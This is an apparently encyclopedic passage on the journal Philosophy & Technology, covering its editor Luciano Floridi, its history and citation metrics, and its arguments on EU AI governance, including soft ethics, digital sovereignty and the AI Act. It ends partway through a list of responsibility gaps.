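# The journal Philosophy &amp; Technology: its place among AI ethics journals and its influence on AI governance

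## The journal, its editor and his research centres at Oxford and Yale

*Philosophy & Technology* is a quarterly academic journal on the philosophy of technology. Springer publishes it, and the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi has edited it since its launch in 2010. Its scope includes AI ethics, the study of right and wrong in building and using AI systems. Springer also publishes four sister journals where much of the same discussion takes place: *Minds and Machines*, *Ethics and Information Technology*, *AI & Society*, and *AI and Ethics*.

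AI governance is a more practical matter. It consists of the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use AI. In Europe two names come up constantly. The High-Level Expert Group was a body of 52 members that the European Commission appointed in 2018 to advise it on AI. The AI Act is the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, which the Commission promoted as "the first ever legal framework on AI", a phrase that Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025) quote in *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*

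Floridi sat on the High-Level Expert Group, which makes the journal's influence hard to isolate. An idea of his that appears in a European document may have come through an article in the journal, his own work as an adviser, or the research groups he has led at Oxford and Yale. The journal is the oldest of these institutions, though accounts of its age differ.

### The journal's history

Reference works variously date the journal from 1988, 2010 or 2011, but library catalogues resolve most of the disagreement. The Texas A&M University Libraries entry *Philosophy & technology* lists the first issue as volume 24, number 1, of March 2011, and the previous title as *Knowledge, Technology & Policy*. The journal continued its predecessor's volume numbering, which had ended at volume 23 in December 2010, according to the entry *Knowledge, technology, & policy* in the catalogue of UNACH, a Chilean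 university.

*Knowledge, Technology & Policy* goes back only to 1998, so it cannot by itself account for the 1988 date. It continued *Knowledge and Policy*, which in turn continued *Knowledge in Society*, according to the Dutch national library's entry (KB's *Knowledge and policy*). The 1988 date comes from *Knowledge in Society*, which began with volume 1 in spring of that year (UNACH's *Knowledge in society*). The volume numbers fit this start date, since one volume a year from 1988 gives volume 23 in 2010 and volume 24 in 2011. The 1988 date therefore counts all three earlier journals.

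The other two dates mark stages of the launch. An announcement of May 2010, headed *Philosophy & Technology* (2010), introduced Floridi, then at the universities of Hertfordshire and Oxford, as editor-in-chief. The first issue followed in March 2011, and a notice headed *New Journal* presented it as a launch. These later dates are the right ones for assessing influence on AI governance, because *Knowledge and Policy*, subtitled "the international journal of knowledge transfer and utilization", covered a different field. Counting from 1988 would also attribute more than two decades of work by others to Floridi's journal.

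There was still some continuity between the two journals, because the predecessor devoted the first double issue of its final volume to Floridi, who was about to edit the new one. Demir (2010), in *The fourth revolution*, introduced the issue, titled *Luciano Floridi's philosophy of technology*, and explained the choice of subject. The "fourth revolution" is Floridi's name for the digital revolution. In *Luciano Floridi*, an interview for the Argentine newspaper *Perfil*, Fontevecchia (2026) summarises his idea that computing has pushed human beings out of the centre of things, as Copernicus, Darwin and Freud did before. Not every contributor to the issue was an admirer, to judge by titles such as "Floridi's fourth revolution and the demise of ethics".

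The new title dropped the word "policy", but the founders still hoped to reach policymakers. The May 2010 announcement listed "policy-making sectors in political institutions and in business and industry" among the intended readers, alongside philosophers and scientists. The founders also wanted authors to offer "constructive solutions" as well as analysis. AI, paired with robotics, was only one of the newer interests listed, along with nanotechnology, genetics, neurotechnology and the philosophy of engineering. The first issue, *Philosophy & Technology* (2011), opened with a three-page editorial on philosophy as a mediator between *physis* and *techne*, the Greek words for nature and craft.

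The journal began as a general one aimed partly at policymakers, and its focus on AI came later. The list of editors partly reflects that change. In 2010 seven executive editors worked under Floridi, none with a stated speciality. A later list gives eleven associate editors, each with a field. David Watson, of University College London, covers AI, data science and machine learning. Alexander Blanchard, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, covers ethics, policy and technology, and Patricia Mindus, of Uppsala University, covers politics and technology.

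### What happens to a submission

Authors submit manuscripts through Springer's online system, and someone in the editorial office first decides whether each one falls within the journal's scope. Research articles that do then go to double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names. Springer puts the average time for peer review at three months and the median time from submission to first decision at nine days, down from fourteen about a year earlier. Referees rarely report within nine days, so editors probably reject at least half of all manuscripts without sending them out, which would make the initial editorial check as important as the review.

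Articles for topical collections, which gather papers on one theme, go through a longer review process. PhilEvents' *CFP*, a call for papers on AI and responsibility, describes the steps. The editorial office passes the manuscript to the guest editors, who send it to reviewers. The reviewers make recommendations, the guest editors add their own, and Floridi, as editor-in-chief, makes the final decision. Revised manuscripts go through the same process again.

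The journal accepts commentaries only by invitation. The editor-in-chief assesses them himself, "in possible cooperation with Executive Editors", and need not send them to outside referees. When the journal started, a commentary was a reply of at most 2,000 words to a published article. The 2010 announcement also provided for review articles, book symposia, focused debates, and "target articles" to be published with short invited responses. Research articles could be up to 10,000 words long.

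Associate editors and board members may submit research to the journal, but they may not handle their own manuscripts, which go through the same double-blind review as any other submission. Floridi, as editor-in-chief, "does not publish original research articles in the journal". These rules are undated, so they describe current practice and may not have applied in 2011.

Floridi's own contributions to the journal are editor letters, short pieces published under his name without double-blind review. Several of them argue about how governments should regulate AI. The journal's published rules do not mention editor letters, and neither did its 2010 list of article types. The closest format in the rules is the commentary, which Floridi himself assesses. The rules do not name anyone else to assess his letters.

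It is not improper for an editor to publish his own letters in the journal. Editors of academic journals have long written editorials, and readers can tell from the label "editor letter" what they are reading. But the practice affects how citations should be counted. A government report that cites one of the letters is citing the opinion of a well-known philosopher who could publish it in his own journal. The citation is little evidence of the reviewers' judgement, because they had no part in choosing the argument. It still adds to the journal's citation figures if the database includes editor letters.

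The ban on original research also has a less obvious effect in the opposite direction. Floridi has to publish his research on AI elsewhere, and the sister journals are among the obvious places. The research articles in *Philosophy & Technology* therefore understate his influence, and his most cited papers often appeared in other journals.

### The Digital Ethics Lab and the Digital Ethics Center

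Floridi had been editing the journal for seven years when the Oxford Internet Institute, where he was professor of philosophy and ethics of information, launched the Digital Ethics Lab under his leadership on 17 May 2017 (Oxford Internet Institute, 2017). The lab's stated aim was to increase the benefits of digital innovation and to avoid or reduce its risks. Its many topics ranged from algorithms and AI to cyberconflict, e-health and virtual reality. The institute promised "translational research on ethics, governance, and policy making", meaning research that others could put to use, and Floridi spoke of providing "independent research, advice, solutions, and strategic options" to interested parties in every sector. Technology companies paid for some of the Oxford work, which is relevant to judging its claim to independence.

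An academic journal cannot easily do what Floridi described there, because it publishes arguments that officials may never read. A lab's researchers can visit officials, respond to a consultation while it is open, or write a commissioned report.

In 2023 Floridi moved to the United States to found the Digital Ethics Center at Yale. His Oxford college, Exeter, announced the move that June in *Professor Luciano Floridi to lead Digital Ethics Center at Yale University* (2023). He started in the autumn as a professor of cognitive science and kept a second chair in Bologna. The college described the new centre as "deeply engaged with informing and steering emerging policy initiatives", a stronger claim than Oxford had made for the lab six years earlier. It also said that the centre's visitors and speakers included civil servants and lawmakers.

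The same announcement listed posts Floridi had held outside the university. He had worked as an ethicist for Google, co-chaired a working group on ethics in data science in the British Cabinet Office, and chaired the advisory board of a 2018 conference of data protection commissioners, which the European Data Protection Supervisor organised. None of these posts formally depended on the journal, but they gave him a degree of access to officials and companies that very few journal editors have.

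The Yale centre started small, with a research team of five, three international fellows and two undergraduate assistants, according to *Yale establishes new Digital Ethics Center under Italian philosopher* in the student newspaper, the Yale Daily News. Early projects dealt with the ethics and law of brain implants and with national control of digital infrastructure. Floridi told the paper that "we can influence legislation, business strategies, educational courses", and compared himself to a town dentist who tells people to floss before it is too late. In September 2024 he began a series of ten weekly workshops, open to anyone at Yale, on subjects such as the ethics of AI and digital sovereignty (Yale Daily News, *New workshop series on digital ethics sparks multidisciplinary interest*, 2024).

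The centre's clearest step towards lawmaking came in 2025 and concerned American states. On 8 May, the Yale Digital Ethics Center wrote on social media that its recent summit had "brought lawmakers & experts together" because more than 700 state AI bills had been introduced in 2024, with no federal framework to guide legislators. The post is the centre's own account. It establishes that people who vote on AI laws attended a meeting organised by Floridi's group, but it doesn't include any bill that was drafted or amended as a result.

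Several of the centre's papers from that spring were on regulation too. Claudio Novelli, Akriti Gaur and Floridi wrote about two possible futures for AI regulation under the Trump administration. Emmie Hine, David Wong and Floridi examined antitrust cases against large technology companies. Another paper argued for open-source AI built in the European Union. The centre announced most of these as papers on SSRN, an online repository where authors post work without waiting for peer review. One, on front-line public servants' use of AI, appeared in the journal *Digital Society*. The centre did not name *Philosophy & Technology* as the place of publication in any of its posts between December 2024 and July 2025. Some of the SSRN papers may have gone there later, or to a sister journal. But a state legislator who read them in May 2025 would have got them directly from the centre rather than through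 a journal.

Floridi was still directing the centre in September 2026, when Fontevecchia interviewed him and ISSNAF, a foundation for Italian researchers in North America, published its own interview, *Luciano Floridi*. In the ISSNAF interview, he set out the thesis of his latest book, that AI systems can act effectively without understanding anything, so responsibility for what they do stays with the people who design, buy and deploy them. He added that talk of superintelligence had drawn attention away from "concrete and dull" risks, and recalled that the High-Level Expert Group had spent its time on bias, accountability and data governance. He was using his experience as an adviser to support a philosophical argument, which makes the two roles hard to separate even in his own account.

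### Shared board members

Some of the journal's board members have also edited competing journals. Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has been editor-in-chief of *Ethics and Information Technology* and has sat on the board of *Philosophy & Technology* since its first list, in May 2010. Mariarosaria Taddeo, of the University of Oxford, has edited *Minds and Machines*. She appears on the later board list but not on the 2010 one.

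Two more people on the later list, Burkhard Schafer of the University of Edinburgh and Peggy Valcke of KU Leuven, have a link to European policy. They were among the thirteen people who wrote the ethical framework published in 2018 by AI4People, a European project that Floridi chaired. *The Moral Check* (2026), a paper on AI governance, lists all thirteen in its references. Watson, the associate editor for AI, has also written with Floridi. In January 2025 the Yale centre publicised a paper by the two of them and a colleague on how policymakers can gain from AI while managing its risks.

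The board lists contain no evidence that the editors of different journals coordinate their decisions, and in a field this small, senior people can be expected to serve on each other's boards. Schafer, Valcke, Taddeo and van den Hoven are four of the 45 members of the later board, not counting the associate editors. Of the 28 people on the scientific board of 2010, 27 are still there. A board this large, with so little turnover, probably does little work as a group. Members lend their names, review papers and suggest authors.

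Because these journals' scholarly communities share board members and co-authors, agreement between them is somewhat weaker evidence that scholars have reached the same view independently. This would apply if *Minds and Machines* published an article from Floridi's circle, or if *Ethics and Information Technology* published a series of papers building on his terms. It would apply even if every paper went through honest double-blind review.

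The lists are also poor evidence of who holds which position in 2026. They are undated, and the later one still places Floridi at Oxford, which he left in 2023. The later list shows that van den Hoven and Taddeo have served on this board and that both have edited a sister journal, but the lists do not show whether either of them still holds both positions.

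## How the journal compares with its sister journals in citations

In 2024 *Philosophy & Technology* had more citations per paper than any of the other 853 philosophy journals in Scopus, Elsevier's citation database, and more than the sister journals that Scopus covers. The comparison with the sister journals is more useful. Other evidence makes it hard to argue that philosophers consider the journal the best in their discipline, though its first place in philosophy is easy to misread that way.

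### The five journals

*AI & Society*, the oldest of the five journals, dates from 1987, according to TU Dresden's library record. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, dates *Minds and Machines* to 1991 and *Ethics and Information Technology* to 1999. He adds that *Minds and Machines* started publishing papers on ethics only under James Moor, its editor from 2001 to 2010. *AI and Ethics*, the youngest, had reached volume 5 by 2025 (AI and Ethics, *Volumes and issues*), which puts its first volume in 2021.

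| Journal | Founded | Editor-in-chief | Scope | Indexed in | Latest measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Philosophy & Technology* | 2010 | Luciano Floridi (2026) | Philosophy of technology, from any tradition | Scopus | CiteScore 11.4 (2024); no Impact Factor |
| *AI & Society* | 1987 | Karamjit S. Gill (probable) | Social, cultural and policy questions about information technology | Scopus, Web of Science | CiteScore 10.9 (2025) |
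| *Ethics and Information Technology* | 1999 | Jeroen van den Hoven (2024) | Moral philosophy applied to information and communication technology | Scopus, Web of Science | CiteScore 10.6 (2025); Impact Factor 4.0 (2025) |
| *Minds and Machines* | 1991 | Mariarosaria Taddeo (2024) | Philosophy of AI and of computer science | Scopus, Web of Science | CiteScore 7.8 (2024); Impact Factor 3.4 (reported December 2025) |
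| *AI and Ethics* | 2021 | John MacIntyre and Larry Medsker (2026) | Ethical, regulatory and policy implications of AI | Neither | None |

The year after each editor's name is roughly the latest for which Springer's website confirms the post. The site still listed Taddeo as editor of *Minds and Machines* and van den Hoven as editor of *Ethics and Information Technology* in about 2024. Gill's position is inferred from the computer science bibliography dblp, which lists a piece by him first in the February 2025 issue of *AI & Society*, where an editorial would normally go.

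Springer's description of *Philosophy & Technology* refers to "technologies" but doesn't mention AI. *AI and Ethics* has the scope closest to AI governance. The EC Library, which serves the European Commission, includes all five journals in its guide to research journals on AI, ethics, bias and fairness. The guide lists 23 titles, including *Energy and AI*, and doesn't rank them, so inclusion is not much of a distinction.

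### CiteScore and the Journal Impact Factor

CiteScore is Scopus's average number of citations per document. For the 2024 score, Scopus counted the citations that a journal's documents from 2021 to 2024 received in those same years, then divided by the number of documents. *Philosophy & Technology* had 3,510 citations to 309 documents, which gives a CiteScore of 11.4.

| Journal | Citations, 2021–24 | Documents, 2021–24 | CiteScore 2024 | Share of documents cited | SJR | SNIP |
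|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Philosophy & Technology* | 3,510 | 309 | 11.4 | 82% | 1.862 | 3.142 |
| *AI & Society* | 6,273 | 643 | 9.8 | 89% | 1.208 | 2.364 |
| *Minds and Machines* | 1,093 | 141 | 7.8 | 76% | 1.339 | 2.504 |
| *Noûs* | 1,012 | 181 | 5.6 | 80% | 2.795 | 3.514 |
| *Ethics* | 343 | 84 | 4.1 | 73% | 1.725 | 4.784 |
| *Mind* | 479 | 148 | 3.2 | 72% | 1.978 | 2.355 |

The last three rows are general philosophy journals, included for comparison.

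*AI & Society* is more widely used than *Philosophy & Technology* by two measures that the average does not show. It received nearly twice as many citations in total, and a larger share of its papers were cited at least once. A single paper can also change the average more in a small journal. One paper with 200 citations adds about 1.4 points to the score of *Minds and Machines*, but only 0.3 to that of *AI & Society*.

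The 2024 score fits the journal's history. Bridge of Knowledge, a Polish research portal, lists the CiteScore of *Philosophy & Technology* as 0.3 in 2012, 2.0 in 2017, 4.4 in 2019, 6.8 in 2022 and 10.4 in 2023. Most of the rise came after 2018.

The scores of two sister journals have kept rising. *AI & Society* scored 9.8 in 2024, and TU Dresden reports 10.9 for 2025. LetPub, a manuscript-editing company, lists *Ethics and Information Technology* at 10.6 in its profile of the journal, up from 9.9 a year earlier. LetPub does not label the years, but its other data suggest they are 2025 and 2024. *AI & Society* could have overtaken *Philosophy & Technology* in 2025 only if the latter's score fell by more than half a point.

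The Journal Impact Factor comes from a different company, Clarivate, which owns the Web of Science database. It uses a shorter window than CiteScore. The 2024 figure is the number of citations made in 2024 to items from 2022 and 2023, divided by the number of citable items from those two years. *Ethics and Information Technology* has a CiteScore of 10.6 and an Impact Factor of 4.0, according to Journal Metrics' *Ethics and Information Technology*. Much of the gap arises because CiteScore counts several years of citations to an older paper, while the Impact Factor counts only one.

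Impact Factors can also change quickly. *Minds and Machines* advertised an Impact Factor of 7.4 for 2022, but MyHuiban, a site that collects journal data, listed it as 3.4 in December 2025. MyHuiban does not give the year of its figure, so it is unclear how quickly the Impact Factor fell.

*Philosophy & Technology* appears to have no Impact Factor. Springer showed none in June 2025 or April 2026, and Bridge of Knowledge lists it as "n/a". The reason is probably a lack of Web of Science coverage rather than the journal's quality. Clarivate has extended Impact Factors to every journal in its Web of Science Core Collection, according to JMIR AI's 2024 announcement of its own admission to Web of Science. The databases Springer lists for *Philosophy & Technology* include Scopus but no Web of Science index.

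This could matter to authors whose employers reward publication in journals with an Impact Factor. National rankings can also differ from CiteScore. Poland's science ministry gives *Philosophy & Technology* 70 points, while Bridge of Knowledge lists 140 for its sister journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. A Polish philosopher whose paper suits both journals has a reason to try *Ethics and Information Technology* first.

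*AI and Ethics* is missing from both databases, judging by the indexing list Springer published for it in May 2026, so it has neither measure. But Springer counted 2.1 million downloads for it in 2025, against 1.5 million for *Philosophy & Technology*. Part of that difference must be due to size, since a single issue of *AI and Ethics* in its fourth volume filled more than 700 pages. A comparison based only on CiteScore would leave out the more downloaded of the two journals, which is also the one most explicitly concerned with regulation.

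### What first place in philosophy is worth

Scopus defines its philosophy category broadly. The 854 journals include *Foundations of Physics*, the *Journal of School Health* and the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, which came second in 2024 with a score of 11.2. *Philosophy & Technology* would have ranked below it with about fifty fewer citations over four years.

Scopus's philosophy category also leaves out a close competitor, *Ethics and Information Technology*, which Scopus classes under library science and computer science applications. Its 2024 score of 9.9 would have put it third. The top-ranked journal has also changed recently. *Minds and Machines* used to advertise itself as first in the philosophy category with a CiteScore of 8.7, apparently for 2022, when *Philosophy & Technology* had 6.8. By 2024 *Minds and Machines* was seventh.

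A bigger problem is that CiteScore doesn't adjust for how much different fields cite. The literary journal *Text Matters* had a 2025 CiteScore of 0.3, which put it in the 58th percentile in literature, according to Text Matters' *Scopus* (2026). *Ethics and Information Technology* had a score of 9.9, which would have placed it third in philosophy but placed it 122nd of 947 in computer science applications. A journal that philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers all cite has an advantage over one that only philosophers cite, even if philosophers think less of it.

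Two other measures are meant to address this. SJR, the SCImago Journal Rank, gives more weight to citations from prestigious journals, and according to Researcher.Life, the weight also depends on the citing journal's subject field. The calculation resembles PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to links from important pages. SNIP, or Source Normalized Impact per Paper, adjusts a journal's citations per paper for how heavily its field cites, so a paper in a field with short reference lists needs fewer citations to score well.

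*Philosophy & Technology* drops from first place in the philosophy category to sixth or lower on both SJR and SNIP. *Noûs* is well ahead of it on SJR, and *Mind* is slightly ahead. On SNIP it trails *Ethics*, *Noûs*, the *Journal of Political Philosophy* and the *Philosophical Review*. This drop would be expected if many of the journal's citations came from fields outside philosophy where authors cite more, but the totals alone don't show where the citations came from.

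*Philosophy & Technology* scored higher than *AI & Society* and *Minds and Machines* on all three measures in 2024, so its lead over them does not depend on which measure is used. The evidence that it leads *Ethics and Information Technology* is weaker because it comes from CiteScore alone.

None of these figures can be applied to a particular article. Clarivate, in its *Journal Citation Reports* (2025), calls it "inappropriate" to use a journal-level measure as a proxy for individual researchers, institutions or articles in tenure decisions. The same caution applies to policy, because an average of eleven citations per paper in a journal does not make a particular article, by Floridi or anyone else, influential.

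### Standing in philosophy and in AI ethics

Citation averages can't show whether people in a field consider a journal central to it. Three publications address that question in different ways, though none was written to rank journals.

Müller, a philosopher who works on AI, describes digital ethics as "firmly marginal or specialist" within academic philosophy. As far as he could tell, no paper on the subject had appeared in *Mind*, *Ethics*, the *Journal of Philosophy*, the *Philosophical Review* or *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, though *Science* and *Nature* had published some. If he is right, *Philosophy & Technology* could lead Scopus's philosophy ranking while publishing work that the discipline's most prestigious journals did not.

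Müller's chapter gives a well-informed insider's view, but he did not search the journals systematically and has a stake in the field's recognition. He expected the situation to change soon, since universities were creating senior posts in digital ethics. The citation gap he noticed has widened. He reported that, as of 2020, the average article in *Mind* was cited twice within four years and the average article in *Minds and Machines* three times. By 2024 the CiteScores were 3.2 for *Mind* and 7.8 for *Minds and Machines*.

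A literature review allows a more direct comparison of the journals, though on a single question. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, looked for work on whether artificial beings such as robots and AI systems deserve rights or moral concern. In August and September 2020 they searched four scientific databases and Google Scholar with phrases such as "robot rights" and "moral patient". They screened 2,692 results, including duplicates, and kept 294. *Ethics and Information Technology* had published 9% of these, *AI & Society* 4% and *Philosophy & Technology* 2%.

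That 2% is about six papers, compared with roughly 26 in *Ethics and Information Technology*. Six is still a relatively high count, because the articles were spread over 105 journals, only four of which had published more than five. *Philosophy & Technology* was also about half the age of *Ethics and Information Technology* at the time, but this probably explains only part of the gap. Harris and Anthis found that the literature was growing exponentially, so much of it appeared when both journals existed.

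The review is good evidence about where the robot rights debate took place up to 2020, but weak evidence about AI ethics as a whole, because the topic is narrow and a journal that specialised in accountability, for example, would barely appear in it. Counting papers also does not show which ones mattered.

In the same review, five of the 294 items relied mainly on Floridi's "information ethics", the theory that everything that exists has some moral value as an informational object. Those five had 1,019 citations, or 17% of the total after Harris and Anthis excluded one very heavily cited book. Floridi set out the theory in 1999, in the first issue of *Ethics and Information Technology*, more than a decade before *Philosophy & Technology* published anything. Little of his considerable influence on this debate can therefore be credited to the journal he edits.

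Much AI ethics research now appears in conference proceedings instead of journals. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared research on AI ethics with research on AI safety. Its AI ethics sample consisted of 1,775 papers from two annual conferences, both founded in 2018, and none from journals. Of these, 942 came from the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and 833 from the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

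Two conferences have been called "the two main venues" for what is now usually called AI ethics. Together they have published well over 200 papers a year, compared with fewer than 80 in *Philosophy & Technology*. Their subjects are often more technical than the journal's, and include algorithmic bias, fairness and practical methods for auditing AI systems. One such method is the model card, a short document that states what a model is for and how well it performs.

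Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh more likely left out the philosophy journals for convenience than out of ignorance. Kasirzadeh holds a post in a philosophy department, and proceedings devoted entirely to AI ethics are easier to collect than the relevant papers in a general journal on technology. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention social media and online forums among their limitations but not the missing journals, so they evidently thought they could represent the field without *Philosophy & Technology* or its sister journals. Someone could test whether the conference authors themselves read the journal by counting how often those 1,775 papers cite it.

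## What the journal has argued about AI regulation

*Philosophy & Technology* has published both editor letters and research articles on how to govern AI. In his letters, which do not go through double-blind review, Floridi took positions on European policy while officials were still developing it. In the research articles, other philosophers test their claims more rigorously but address narrower questions less closely tied to legislation, such as what a bank owes a customer whose loan application its software has rejected.

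### Ethics beyond what the law requires

Soft ethics is the idea Floridi can best claim as his own. He introduced it in an eight-page editor letter, *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (Floridi, 2018), prompted by a recurring question about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. People asked why a company that already complies with the law should bother with ethics. Floridi answered that law resembles the rules of a game, which determine which moves are legal but not which moves would win, where winning means having a better society.

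He then divided ethics into hard and soft. Hard ethics is the moral reasoning that people use to make or change law. His examples were the campaign against apartheid and Iceland's requirement that employers prove they pay men and women equally. Soft ethics, which he also called "post-compliance ethics", covers the same moral questions but takes existing law as given and concerns what one ought to do beyond it.

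A food delivery company that meets every requirement of employment law still has to decide whether to pay its couriers for time spent waiting and whether to tell them how its software allocates orders. No regulator will punish it if it does neither. In another editor letter, *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, Floridi (2019) gave two brief examples of such choices: offering gig workers better conditions than the law requires, and keeping a medical procedure under human supervision even where full automation would be legal.

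Floridi argued that soft ethics is appropriate only where the law is already morally good, by which he mainly meant the European Union. He thought it a mistake to rely on soft ethics in China, North Korea or Russia, where governments disregard human rights, or in the United States, where he believed regulation first needed changing. Without this condition, a company could obey a bad law and describe any small improvement on it as ethics.

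The condition is hard to apply, though, because Floridi judges a legal system as a whole. A generally good system can contain a bad law, or have no law on the matter at hand. In 2018 the European Union had no law specifically on AI, so anyone arguing for one was doing hard ethics by his definition. *Soft ethics* (Floridi, 2018), a sequel, applied the distinction to the GDPR, where it fits better because there was a detailed law to go beyond.

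In the two years before the 2019 letter, organisations issued more than 70 sets of recommendations on AI ethics. Floridi described five ways organisations could misuse these recommendations.

| Risk | What it means | Floridi's main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics shopping | Picking whichever principles justify what an organisation already does | Clear public standards that everyone shares |
| Ethics bluewashing | Making misleading claims or superficial changes in order to look more ethical | Transparency, public education and, later, certification |
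| Ethics lobbying | Using ethics to delay, weaken or avoid good and necessary legislation | Good laws, proper enforcement and public exposure |
| Ethics dumping | Doing research abroad that would be unacceptable at home, then importing the results | Ethical conditions on research funding, and certification of products |
| Ethics shirking | Doing less ethical work in places where it seems to bring less return | Clear allocation of responsibility |

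Floridi borrowed some of these terms. The European Commission had coined "ethics dumping" in 2013, and "shirking" came from finance. His contribution was to apply them to digital technology, as in his example of a company that trains face recognition software on people's data in a country with weak privacy law and then sells the software in Europe.

In ethics lobbying, a company cites its voluntary commitments as a reason for parliament not to regulate it. This matters most for regulation because it is how soft ethics is most likely to go wrong. Floridi accepted that even the suspicion of such lobbying could discredit self-regulation altogether. He still wanted to keep self-regulation as a supplement to law where legislation does not yet exist or needs interpreting.

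Floridi's remedy for ethics shopping was the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which the High-Level Expert Group had published a few weeks earlier. He disclosed in his notes that he belonged to the group. His membership gives readers more reason to discount his choice of these guidelines than his reasoning, since any single authoritative standard would make picking and choosing more obvious, whoever wrote it.

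### Digital sovereignty and the proposed AI Act

In 2020 Floridi turned from how companies should behave to who should have power over them. His editor letter *The Fight for Digital Sovereignty* (Floridi, 2020) began with Britain's coronavirus contact-tracing app. That June the government gave up its own centralised design and accepted the decentralised system that Apple and Google supported, as Germany and Italy had done earlier. An Apple executive had said in a webinar that the two companies could disable the system region by region once it was no longer needed.

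Floridi defined digital sovereignty as control of the digital, including data, software, hardware, technical standards, online services, processes such as cloud computing, and infrastructure such as cables and satellites. He used "control" to mean the ability to influence something and to correct it when it deviates. This control comes in degrees, and its holders can pool or transfer it.

He argued that companies and states hold different kinds of power. Companies design and build the technology, so they determine the nature and speed of change. States can steer its direction through law, taxation and public procurement. He thought European countries would steer better together, and compared this to the euro, for which member states pooled control of their currency but kept control of their taxes. The GDPR had already moved control of data to the European level, and he suggested doing the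 same for AI and 5G networks. He dismissed attempts to build national champions as outdated.

This raises a problem of legitimacy, since voters elect national governments and it is less clear who authorises a European one. Floridi compared three arrangements. In a confederation, each state has its own mandate from its people and can leave. In a federation, the people authorise every level directly. In the mixed arrangement he preferred, people authorise their states, which authorise European institutions in certain areas. He admitted this would be the hardest to design and to explain to voters.

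The weakest step in his argument is the claim that sovereignty is not rivalrous, meaning that a holder can share it without losing it. That is plausible for European states, which have agreed procedures for settling disputes, but it fits his opening example badly. If a government wants a contact-tracing system to keep running and Apple wants to switch it off, only one of them can get its way.

The letter did not settle what "digital sovereignty" means. That December, Floridi and five colleagues submitted a much longer study, *Safeguarding European values with digital sovereignty* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021), to *Internet Policy Review*. It examined statements by European institutions and the policies meant to achieve digital sovereignty, and still found enough uncertainty about the definition to make the policy's success hard to assess. *Beyond sovereignty as authority* offers a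 rival interpretation, in which digital sovereignty is mainly an economic, societal and geopolitical project and political sovereignty is not the aim. On that reading, Floridi's question about legitimacy is much less urgent.

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The journal received and accepted Floridi's response, an editor letter titled *The European Legislation on AI* (Floridi, 2021), on 23 May and published it online six weeks after the proposal. Floridi called the proposal a good starting point and said he would examine its philosophy, leaving legal and technical details to others.

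Floridi approved of the proposed EU regulation's reach. It would bind every member state directly and apply to any AI system that affected European citizens, wherever the provider was based. Companies would find it hard to ignore a market of 450 million people, especially with fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Many would then follow the European rules elsewhere, because one set of procedures is simpler than several. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect. Floridi also welcomed that the proposal did not treat AI systems as legal persons and that it adopted the expert group's ethical guidelines. He was praising lawmakers for following advice he had helped write, though he mentioned that he belonged to the group.

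His criticisms were more useful for revising the text. He wanted stronger means of redress for people harmed by AI systems, as the AI4People project had recommended. He thought the ban on manipulative systems was vague enough to catch harmless ones. The proposal also expected training data to be "free of errors and complete", which almost no public database is, so he suggested setting minimum quality thresholds. He also returned to ethics dumping, warning that inspectors who checked only whether an imported medical device currently complied could miss that its maker had trained it on unlawfully obtained data.

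The most philosophical criticism was Floridi's claim that the term "high-risk" conflated two kinds of danger. He thought the law should make systems resilient if they are dangerous when they fail, as self-driving systems are, and resist the use of systems that are dangerous because they work. The distinction is sound, but his example of the second kind was live biometric identification by police, which he himself said the proposal banned. The drafters had already separated it from the systems they meant to permit under conditions. Software that ranks job applicants would have been a better example, because the proposal did class it as high-risk and it can do harm while working as its owner intends.

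### Who answers for an automated decision

Floridi's letter addressed responsibility in one sentence, placing it entirely with the people behind an AI system, a view he still held in 2026. Two research articles in the journal show how many questions this leaves unanswered. Reuben Binns's article took more than four months to be accepted, and Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci's took ten, both far longer than the letter.

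In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) asked what would count as a good enough explanation of an automated decision. The article appeared online in May 2017 and then in a 2018 issue on the governance of algorithms. By his definition, a bank is accountable to a loan applicant if it must justify its decision and may face some sanction when the justification is inadequate. European data protection law already gave people a right to some account of the logic behind automated decisions, but a person can receive such an account without having reason to accept it.

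However, the bank and the applicant may reasonably disagree about the standards. The bank might defend its software by its record of accurate predictions. The applicant might reply that it is unfair to judge one person by the behaviour of others. Always applying the bank's standards would make accountability a formality, while always applying the applicant's would let anyone veto even a careful and accurate system.

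Binns looked for a solution in public reason, an idea from political philosophy associated with John Rawls. It requires that the rules people impose on one another be justifiable by principles that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or wider moral outlook. The bank would have to justify its system by such principles, and the applicant would have to base any objection on them too. Binns gave the example of a tenant whom landlords had preferred because of his religion. If a new scoring system removed that bias, he would have no valid complaint about losing his advantage.

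Binns also considered whether requiring operators to justify their systems was redundant, since democratic laws should already reflect public reason. He answered that legislators cannot foresee how each system will develop, and that having to justify a particular system can expose unnoticed breaches of the law. He thought operators of systems too opaque to explain could still be asked what goals the systems served, and that "the neural network produced it" might fail as a justification. He left the list of shared principles to continuing debate among citizens, so a regulator could take a test for explanations from the article but would still have to supply most of the test's content.

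Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, began with an older puzzle. In 2004 Andreas Matthias had argued that machines which learn become unpredictable even to their makers. Since blame requires knowledge and control, there may be nobody to blame for what they do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divided this one gap into four:

- The culpability gap appears when an AI system causes wrongful harm and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. In a road crash, for instance, the driver, the carmaker and the software supplier may each have been unable to foresee what happened.
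- The moral accountability gap appears when people cannot explain their own decisions to one another. A doctor who relies on diagnostic software may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
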